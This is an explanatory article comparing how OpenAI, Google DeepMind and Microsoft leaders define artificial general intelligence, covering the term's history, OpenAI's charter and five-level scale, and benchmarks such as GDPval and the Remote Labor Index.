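# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders define artificial general intelligence

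## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, human-like competence, unlike software that does a single job, such as playing chess, however well. Beyond that rough idea, people who use the term disagree about what it requires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" with no single threshold, and attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions.

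Those differences now show in public. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within two weeks Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. These two remarks alone don't show whether Brockman and Legg disagree about what the machines can do or only about what "AGI" means.

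### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He was writing about arms races, and feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would push rival states to strike first. He used the phrase for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to have skills irrelevant to the job.

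The phrase did not spread from there, but was later coined again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ways to build AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He objected to "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, because it implied that existing systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Someone pointed out Gubrud's paper to him only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework paper from Google DeepMind, dates Legg's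 suggestion to 2001 and also treats it as independent of Gubrud.

Goertzel had doubts about the words "general" and "intelligence". He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. He also thought that nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

The first people to use the term "AGI" rallied around it. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes them as outsiders who kept going through the lean 1990s, when, as Goertzel recalls, people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase". Legg brought the idea into business when he co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. According to a profile on the website of the petroleum engineers' society SPE, another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, took the stage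 in San Francisco in August 2010. He began to tell the audience what he was going to talk about building, stalled, and then said "AGI".

OpenAI wrote a definition of AGI into its charter in 2018. It later signed a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights to its technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026. The term began as a book title, and by then it had, in Musser's phrase, "steered trillions of dollars in investment".

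### Who is speaking

Two of the five standards these leaders use come from OpenAI, where Sam Altman is chief executive and Greg Brockman is president. Under the company's charter, AGI must work largely on its own and do most economically valuable work better than people do. OpenAI also has an internal five-level scale, which became public in July 2024 and runs from chatbots to systems that do the work of an organisation.

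Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He led Google DeepMind as chief executive until August 2026, then became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Nolan describes the move as formalising Hassabis's shift from day-to-day management towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI.

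Google DeepMind's senior people do not all use the same definition of AGI. Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, helped develop its 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle. His own definition, "minimal AGI", is less demanding than Hassabis's. In September 2026 Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google president, became directors of the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI much as Hassabis does, though the institute warns, as Constantin noted, that its essays are not Google's official view.

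Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, judges AI by its effect on the economy rather than by laboratory results. By his test, AI will have succeeded when economic growth rises to around 10% a year. According to Huxiu, Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and took a stake of about 27% when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that surpasses human beings, and people often confuse it with AGI. The early AGI researchers distinguished the two but expected AGI to lead to ASI. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a definition from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent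 human.

A definition of AGI has to distinguish generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, how well it does each of them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives other examples of narrow superhuman ability, including Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The first large language models, by contrast, would attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that AGI arrived with those early models because they were general. He complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean artificial superintelligence (ASI).

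Google DeepMind's levels rate both performance and generality. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of levels, which uses "artificial superintelligence" only for a general system that outperforms every human. A narrow system that outperforms every human at its task, such as a chess engine, is "superhuman narrow AI".

In practice, the gap between human-level and superhuman AI could be small. Gubrud pointed out in 1997 that a machine with merely human reasoning would not tire, would have instant access to databases and fast calculation, and could be in thousands of places at once, because a factory can copy it without twenty years of schooling. He concluded that reproducing human intelligence probably already means surpassing human capability. A system judged human-level on a single answer might therefore be judged superhuman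 on a month's output.

### The choices

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks count. OpenAI chose economically valuable work, while Hassabis chose cognitive capabilities, which include learning a game for pleasure even if nobody would pay for it. Whether physical work counts is a common source of confusion. Gubrud's list included flying an aircraft, but a system could meet a purely cognitive standard without being able to carry a tray across a room. Some researchers distrust lists of tasks altogether. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns something it has never been taught, according to Huxiu's summary of his view. By that definition, a long record of good results proves little if the system needed enormous amounts of training to achieve them.

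A definition must also settle how many of those tasks a system must master. The difference between "most" and "all" matters because current systems have uneven ability, and a single serious weakness is enough to fail a standard of "all". In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness by adapting human psychological tests to ten cognitive areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very poorly at storing new long-term memories. Newer models are still uneven. In September 2026 the DeepMind Institute's directors wrote that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, and that they expected those gaps to close soon.

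A definition of AGI has to settle which humans the machine should match. On Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things "people can typically do". Hendrycks and colleagues used a well-educated adult as the standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that expert surveys often use a definition in which a machine must match or beat a typical human in most professions. "Typical human" here could mean a typical person, who cannot practise law or surgery, or a typical member of each profession. On the second reading, the machine needs the skills of a lawyer, a surgeon and many other specialists, which no individual has ever combined.

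Autonomy is how far a system works without human direction or correction. A lawyer might ask a chatbot to draft one clause and then check the result, or hand over a whole case and let the system decide which documents it needs. The legal knowledge could be the same in both cases. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, so drafting the clause would not by itself qualify the chatbot. Google DeepMind's 2023 framework treats autonomy separately from capability, so a very capable system can still work under close human direction.

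A definition may also concern either what a system can do (capability) or what people actually use it to do (deployment). Gubrud asked only whether systems could replace human brains in a job. Another proposal in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* is that with human-level AI, most of the tasks people do for pay "could be automated", whether or not any employer has automated them. Nadella's test depends on deployment, because even a very capable system adds nothing to economic growth if no business uses it. Deployment can lag capability by years while firms reorganise their work and regulators decide what to allow. Growth can also rise for reasons that have little to do with AI, so a test based on growth needs some way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

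Some definitions set a single threshold, and others set several levels. The charter definition has one threshold, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's internal scale has five levels, and Google DeepMind's framework has six, including a level zero for no AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that the framework treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, which makes any single threshold somewhat arbitrary. Levels let an observer record progress without declaring that AGI exists. But if a contract takes effect when AGI exists, anyone applying a scale with several levels to it must still choose which level counts as AGI.

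Finally, a definition has to settle who decides whether AGI has been reached. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any such declaration. Huxiu reports that since April 2026 neither company's rights have depended on one. Nadella's test would rely on economic statistics, which no AI company compiles. The other standards include no judge from outside the company. Hu Zhe, who wrote the Huxiu commentary, remarks that the people who set the exam are also the ones who take it.

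The table below places the five standards on these seven choices. "Open" means that the wording of the standard does not settle the point.

| Choice | Charter definition (OpenAI) | Five-level scale (OpenAI) | Levels of AGI (Google DeepMind) | All-capabilities standard (Hassabis) | Growth test (Nadella) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Economically valuable work | From conversation to the work of an organisation | Cognitive tasks | Human cognitive capabilities | No list of tasks |
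| How many | Most | Open | A wide range | All | Does not apply |
| Which humans | "Humans", with no further detail | At the top level, a whole organisation | Skilled adults, by percentile | Humans in general | None; the comparison is with ordinary growth |
| Autonomy | High | Rises with the level | A separate scale | Open | Open |
| Capability or deployment | Capability, on the plainest reading | Capability | Capability | Capability | Deployment |
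| Threshold or grades | One threshold | Five grades | Six grades, including one for no AI | One threshold | One figure, around 10% a year |
| Who gives the verdict | Open in the charter; for a time OpenAI's board, under the Microsoft contract | OpenAI | Open | Open | Economic statistics |

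## OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work

OpenAI published its charter in 2018 to set out how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI also made a promise that depends on this definition. If another project that took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Success here means building AGI, so a rival about to automate most office work, but no nursing or bricklaying, would trigger the promise under some readings of the definition and not under others.

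### The wording

The term "highly autonomous" excludes systems that need constant direction, but OpenAI did not specify how much help is too much. A strict reader might allow only the guidance that an experienced employee gets from a manager, while a lenient one might accept a system that stops for advice every hour.

OpenAI's definition refers to "systems", in the plural. Under a literal reading, a group of narrow programs could satisfy it if together they covered most economically valuable work. One might read X-rays, another write software and another translate contracts. OpenAI presumably had a single broad system in mind, since it was defining *general* intelligence, but the wording does not require one.

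A system could outperform people by doing better work, working faster or costing less, and these measures can conflict. For example, a program might translate a contract in a minute for a few cents, while a professional translator would take a day and produce a slightly better version. How much the difference in quality matters depends on the client. On any of these measures, a machine that only matched people at every job in the economy would not meet the charter's definition, which requires it to outperform them.

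OpenAI did not specify which humans AGI must outperform, or whether those humans may use tools. Many accountants now work with AI, and a system that outperforms an accountant working alone might still do worse than an accountant who uses it.

"Economically valuable work" covers anything that people pay for, and perhaps anything they would pay for if they had to. The phrase defines AGI by results, and OpenAI's definition does not mention understanding, consciousness or the ability to learn. Using economic value is also practical because money gives different kinds of work a common unit. An economist can use labour market prices to add up an hour of bookkeeping and an hour of surgery, but there is no obvious way to weigh a good memory against good eyesight.

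### More than half of what?

"Most" could mean more than half of all tasks, hours, wages or whole jobs. These measures can give very different results, as an invented economy of one clerk, five administrators and four engineers shows. Each person works 40 hours a week on ten tasks, and an AI system does some of those tasks better than they do.

| Workers | Weekly pay, each | Tasks the AI does better, each | Share of working time on those tasks | Weekly pay for those tasks, all workers in the row |
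|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clerk | $500 | 10 of 10 | 100% | $500 |
| 5 administrators | $700 | 6 of 10 | 60% | $2,100 |
| 4 engineers | $1,500 | 5 of 10 | 15% | $900 |
| Whole economy | $10,000 in total | 60 of 100 in total | 46% | $3,500 |

The AI outperforms people at most of the tasks, 60%. But those tasks take up only 184 of the 400 hours that people work, or 46%, and account for 35% of wages. The engineers earn most of the money, and the AI is better only at their minor tasks, such as filling in timesheets and booking travel. The clerk's job is the only one in which the AI does every task better, so the AI could do just 10% of jobs without human help.

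Someone could still truthfully say that AI outperforms people at most of the tasks in most jobs, since it does so in the clerk's job and the five administrators' jobs.

Even the count of tasks is unreliable, because tasks have no natural boundaries. Suppose a consultant rewrites the engineers' job descriptions and splits each of the five tasks they still do better than the AI into two. The economy now has 120 tasks, and the AI does better at 60 of them. That is exactly half, so the AI no longer outperforms people at "most" tasks, even though neither the AI nor the work has changed.

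Weighting work by wages seems closest to "economically valuable", since wages reflect what people pay for the work, but it is imperfect because pay also reflects scarcity and bargaining power. Counting whole jobs fits "highly autonomous" best, because a system that can do only part of a job still needs a person for the rest. Counting tasks is easiest, and it gives the most favorable result for the AI in this example.

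### Hard cases

In OpenAI's definition, "economically valuable" work could mean only paid work, or any work that would cost money to replace. A nursery worker and a father may both spend an afternoon feeding a toddler and keeping her away from the stairs, but only the nursery worker is paid. The father's afternoon counts only under the broader reading, which also includes a great deal of other cooking, cleaning and nursing at home. Most of that work is physical and personal, so counting it would make the threshold much harder for software to reach.

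Paid physical work raises a similar problem. The definition does not exclude it, and a system without a body cannot lay bricks. Such a system could still outperform humans at "most" work if desk work made up more than half of the total. Whether software counts as AGI would then depend partly on the economy, so the same program might qualify in a country where most people work in offices but not in one where most people farm.

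The definition also has a strange consequence if work is valued at current prices, because an AI can move further from AGI by making its own tasks cheaper. In the invented economy, suppose employers give the AI its 60 tasks and the price of those tasks falls by nine-tenths, from $3,500 to $350. The value of all work is now $6,850, and the AI's tasks make up 5% of it, down from 35%.

Economists can avoid this by using prices from before AI took over the work, but then the list of work goes out of date. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) note in *Remote Labor Index* that electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the new jobs those people retrained for. A machine could therefore master every job on an old list and be useless for the work people do now. If someone keeps updating the list instead, the threshold may recede as AI improves, because people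 will move into whatever work AI still does badly. Mazeika and colleagues think AI may break this pattern, because a system that could do all of today's remote work without being tailored to those tasks would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs too.

Some systems outperform people only under supervision. For example, an AI might prepare ten tax returns, nine of them better than an accountant's and one with a serious error. If nothing marks out the faulty return, the accountant has to read all ten. The accountant and the AI together may well outperform the accountant alone, but the AI is not highly autonomous. If it could flag the faulty return as uncertain, the accountant would need to read only that one. Two systems with the same 90% success rate can therefore differ greatly in autonomy. The seriousness of the errors and how easily people can find them also matter.

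### How the definition could be measured

To test fully whether a system meets the charter's definition, researchers would need to list all the work in an economy and weight each item by its value at prices from a fixed date. They would have people and machines do a sample of that work, ask judges to compare the results without knowing who or what produced them, and record how much help the machines received. They would then report the results by tasks, hours, wages and jobs to show how much the outcome depends on the measure used. The closest attempts so far cover only work that people do on a computer.

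OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on what it calls "economically valuable tasks", and TechCrunch's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* connects the benchmark with the charter's definition. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, whose members together earn $3 trillion a year. To select them, the researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital.

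Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a design file or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with an AI model's without being told which was which, although the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The comparison was also partly subjective, and human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

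The main score is the share of comparisons in which the graders judged the AI's work as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to TechCrunch. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

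The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for the model, do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs its own version of the benchmark and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra would be expected to win about 44 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons with Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work on each task.

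GPT-5.5's 84.9% is not the share of economically valuable work at which AI outperforms people. The figure includes ties, while the charter requires AI to do better than humans. It also doesn't weight tasks by pay. Each of the 44 occupations supplies five of the 220 graded tasks, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. The US wage data that Patwardhan and colleagues used cover 831 occupations, and they chose the 44 only from those suited to computer work.

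Patwardhan and colleagues also left out much of what office workers do. GDPval has no tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Each request contains all the background the model needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. When the researchers removed some of that background, the models did worse.

The benchmark also doesn't establish much about autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that AI could save experts time and money, but in their main scenario an expert reviews each result, asks the model to try again if the result is unsatisfactory, and does the job personally if the model keeps failing. Models' work needed considerable checking in 2025. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Instructing the model to check its work more carefully eliminated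 the squares and, together with other instructions, raised its share of wins by five percentage points. Scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model.

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test of autonomy. Mazeika and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mainly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, video games, product designs and audio editing. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The most expensive project cost over $10,000.

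An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as being of at least the same standard. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The evaluators found that 45.6% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Some agents made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed between views. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisations.

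GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. It scored roughly 40% on GDPval, nearly three times GPT-4o's 13.7%, but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Mazeika and colleagues explain that GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Good results there suggest that AI can help people with their work, but don't show whether it can finish a whole project alone. This is like the difference between tasks and jobs in the invented economy, since one weak step can spoil a project even if the AI does the others well.

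The index also shows how counting work differs from counting money. Mazeika and colleagues value each project at what the freelancer charged for it, so a fall in the price of AI work does not affect the total. Manus completed 2.5% of projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991 (1.2%). Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180).

Scores on the index have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported an automation rate of 41.3% for the model, more than 16 times the best result 13 months earlier. The same table lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. If "most" means more than half of the projects, even Fable 5.2 falls short, though a model could pass that threshold soon at the recent pace.

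Crossing it would not settle whether the system met the charter definition. The projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that involve dealing with a client (such as tutoring) and work in teams (such as project management). They also dropped work that evaluators could not easily judge on a web page, such as the server side of software. They acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at the kinds of work they omitted. GDPval also omits many of these kinds of work, so high scores on both benchmarks would be little evidence that an AI could care for a patient or run a team.

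### How OpenAI has used the definition

In a later essay on preparing for AGI, OpenAI departed from the charter's wording and described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This description leaves out autonomy and economically valuable work. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but could not carry out a week-long project, might be smarter than humans without outperforming them at most jobs. A tireless and very fast system might outperform humans at most jobs without being smarter than them. In the same essay, OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", but also cited the charter's promise to help a rival that was close to building it.

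By 2025 OpenAI also had an internal five-level scale and, in its dealings with Microsoft, a reported definition based on profit. Early that year Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. By June his tone had changed, and he told a conference held by the software company Snowflake, "I think mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter," according to AI Magazine (2025). He added that even the same person will often define it differently.

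Altman did so himself that August, after the release of GPT-5. When CNBC asked whether the model brought AGI closer, he answered, "I think it's not a super useful term," in a report that Newsio (2025) reprinted. *OpenAI CEO Says 'AGI' Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) covers the same interview, in which Altman mentioned a definition close to the charter's, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, but objected that the nature of work keeps changing. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* reports that he also judged GPT-5 not to be AGI because it could not keep learning on its own. The charter definition doesn't require this, so a system that learned nothing after its release could meet it by doing most jobs better than people.

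Other executives were also moving away from the term. Fortune (2025) described a "wholesale vibe shift toward pragmatism" in the industry that summer. Altman was still using the word in October, though loosely. He told the technology newsletter Stratechery that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*).

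Altman discussed AGI in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which accompanied *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (Kantrowitz, 2025) on 18 December. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying of AGI that "we never defined that". He proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and move on to superintelligence.

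OpenAI had defined AGI seven years earlier. Altman may have meant that nobody had defined it precisely enough to tell whether it had arrived, since he called the term "very under-defined" in the same interview (The Deep View, *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*). That is a fair criticism of the charter's wording, but the wording still rules out some systems. Two months before the interview, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had failed 97.5% of its projects, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most work.

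Altman also suggested defining superintelligence as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person, even one assisted by AI. This definition is clearer than the charter about the human side of the comparison, because it names particular jobs and includes people who use AI. It would be far harder to test, because a person and an AI system could not each serve the same presidency to compare the results.

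On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement under Altman's name that lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It is about twice as long as the charter but uses "AGI" only twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, and does not define it. One use is in the mission, which is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The other is in a remark that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The statement omits the charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI.

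heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the statement as a turn from the long-term risks of AGI to present questions of power and economics. The count of words fits that reading, though OpenAI did not withdraw the charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. Nor did the company give up the term. In June OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with the same mission, and Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" followed in September. In November, visitors to OpenAI's *About* page could still read that AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work.

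## OpenAI's five-level scale

The charter has a single threshold, so OpenAI can't use it to describe a system that is partway there. On 9 July 2024, the company introduced a five-level scale to employees at an all-hands meeting. Bloomberg made it public two days later in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*.

Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that describes each level in a few words. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists these descriptions, which are sometimes worded more loosely than those in Bloomberg's article.

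| Level | Name | Wording of the OpenAI document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Talks with people in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | "Human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3 | Agents | "Systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
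| 4 | Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

The differences in wording matter most at Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the difference is between taking an action, which a program that reserves a restaurant table can do, and working unattended for several days, which it can't. At Level 4, the difference is between aiding in invention, which a chemistry database can do, and inventing something, which it can't.

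OpenAI's executives told employees that the company was at Level 1 but close to reaching Level 2. At the same meeting, they demonstrated a research project based on GPT-4. An unnamed person familiar with the demonstration told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some human-like reasoning.

Executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI had drawn up the scale and considered it a work in progress. They planned to show it to investors and other outsiders, and to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board, after which they might adjust the levels. Bloomberg's article mentions no test for deciding when a system has reached a level. Axios doubted that the new terms were clearer than "AGI" and suggested that AI companies may only have moved their "hand-waving" to a different vocabulary.

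### Five roles

OpenAI's levels describe five different roles and mostly don't specify how well a system has to perform them. A system that spends three days organising a conference and makes serious mistakes still counts as an agent. Axios compared the scale to the one carmakers use for self-driving cars, but the carmakers' levels all measure how much of the driving the car does.

Only Level 2 sets a standard of individual human skill, that of a person with a doctorate and no tools. The standard is loose because a physicist and a historian with doctorates can solve different problems. Excluding tools also makes the standard easier for a machine to meet, since few people with doctorates can do long calculations in their heads.

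AI need not reach the levels in order, because they describe different roles. Many people could spend a week arranging someone else's house move, the kind of work Level 3 describes, without being able to solve doctorate-level problems (Level 2). Similarly, an AI system might do all the work of a company that washes hotel sheets (Level 5) without being an innovator (Level 4), since such a company may have invented nothing in decades.

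AI has already skipped levels in a narrow field. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, partly with a play known as move 37. In an April 2026 interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called it a creative move that no human would have come up with and said it changed people's understanding of the game. AlphaGo was in that sense an innovator, but it had not reached Level 1 because it couldn't hold a conversation.

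This makes it hard to say which level a company has reached. A model that makes scientific discoveries but can't be trusted to work alone for a day would be at Level 4 if models are ranked by the highest role they can fill, but at Level 2 if they must also fill every lower role. OpenAI's published descriptions don't include a rule for such cases.

### Which level is AGI?

None of the five levels is labelled "AGI". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at Level 4, Level 5 or some future Level 6, and where superintelligence would fit. Bloomberg called Level 3 a tier "on the way to AGI", which suggests that AGI comes later, but the phrase was Bloomberg's, not OpenAI's.

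The charter definition doesn't settle the matter either. There is a reasonable case for each of the top three levels.

Level 3 fits because most paid work requires neither invention nor the ability to run a company. The clerk and the administrators in the invented economy could do their jobs by carrying out assignments that last a few hours or days. An AI agent that could do such assignments better than people in most occupations would meet the charter's definition. But Level 3 requires only that the agent act, not that it do the work well, which weakens this argument.

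The case for Level 4 is that outperforming experts often requires finding a new solution. An engineer whose bridge design won't fit the site has to think of another. A system that can only repeat known methods might also fall behind as people move into new kinds of work. However, invention is a small part of most people's jobs. An AI system could design excellent drugs and still be bad at bookkeeping, teaching and sales.

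Level 5 fits the words "highly autonomous" best, because a system that can do all the work of an organisation, including management, doesn't need a person to divide a project into tasks and check the results. But the charter compares AI with humans, and a large organisation can do things that no individual can. AI could outperform almost every employee of an airline at that employee's own job before it could run the airline. However, a two-person plumbing firm is also an organisation, and a system that could do only that firm's work would be far from able to do most of the work in the economy.

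So a system's level isn't enough to show that it meets the charter's definition, which also depends on how many kinds of work the system can do and whether it does them better than people.

### The unpublished paper

OpenAI's researchers also wrote a paper about the scale, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". In mid-2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had not released it and that, according to people familiar with the matter, the company's contract with Microsoft was one reason.

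The contract gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about defining AGI, since Microsoft's licences covered only "pre-AGI technology", as Goldman notes. If OpenAI had published detailed criteria for each stage of AI, Microsoft could have used them to dispute a declaration that came too early. WIRED's sources similarly said that specific claims about AI's capabilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI.

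OpenAI replied that the five levels were an early attempt to classify stages of AI and the terms for them, and that it had not held the paper back to protect the Microsoft partnership. The first claim fits OpenAI's description of the levels in July 2024 as a work in progress. Researchers often abandon early drafts for other reasons, and the public evidence doesn't show how much the Microsoft contract affected the decision not to publish this one.

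A year before WIRED's report, Goldman suspected that the scale's vagueness was useful to OpenAI. She wrote that outsiders could not know how close Level 2 was to AGI, and "that may be exactly the point".

### What OpenAI's leaders have claimed since

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Altman said that month the company had reached Level 2. In 2026, he and Brockman described progress in other ways.

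Brockman told Kantrowitz in April that he was "basically like 70-80% there" on AGI by his own definition. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and said it would still be uneven but able to do "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer". His description sounds more like a very good agent than an AI organisation, and it leaves out physical work, which the charter does not. Brockman admitted that where to draw the line was more a matter of feeling than science.

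*奥尔特曼最新访谈* ("Altman's latest interview"; 茄子, 2026) reports that in July Altman divided AI products into three stages. The first was chatbots, the second was coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, and the third would be persistent agents that work on their own for long periods, like an AI employee or colleague. The first stage matches Level 1, and the other two fall under Level 3. Reasoning doesn't have its own stage because Altman's stages describe what OpenAI sells, and reasoning is now a feature of its chatbots and agents.

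### The automated researcher

OpenAI has set target dates for one role, the AI researcher. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This resembles Level 3, but Level 3 is about how many days the AI can keep working, while the intern definition is about how many days a person would need. An agent that finished a researcher's three-day task in an hour might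 still be unable to work unattended for three days. When Kantrowitz asked in April about the automated researcher due that autumn, Brockman described a more ambitious system than this intern, one that could do everything an OpenAI research scientist does, from beginning to end, with people closely involved in managing it.

OpenAI published figures with the announcement on how its researchers use agents. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, meaning that agents ran for almost 25 hours for every eight hours of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth.

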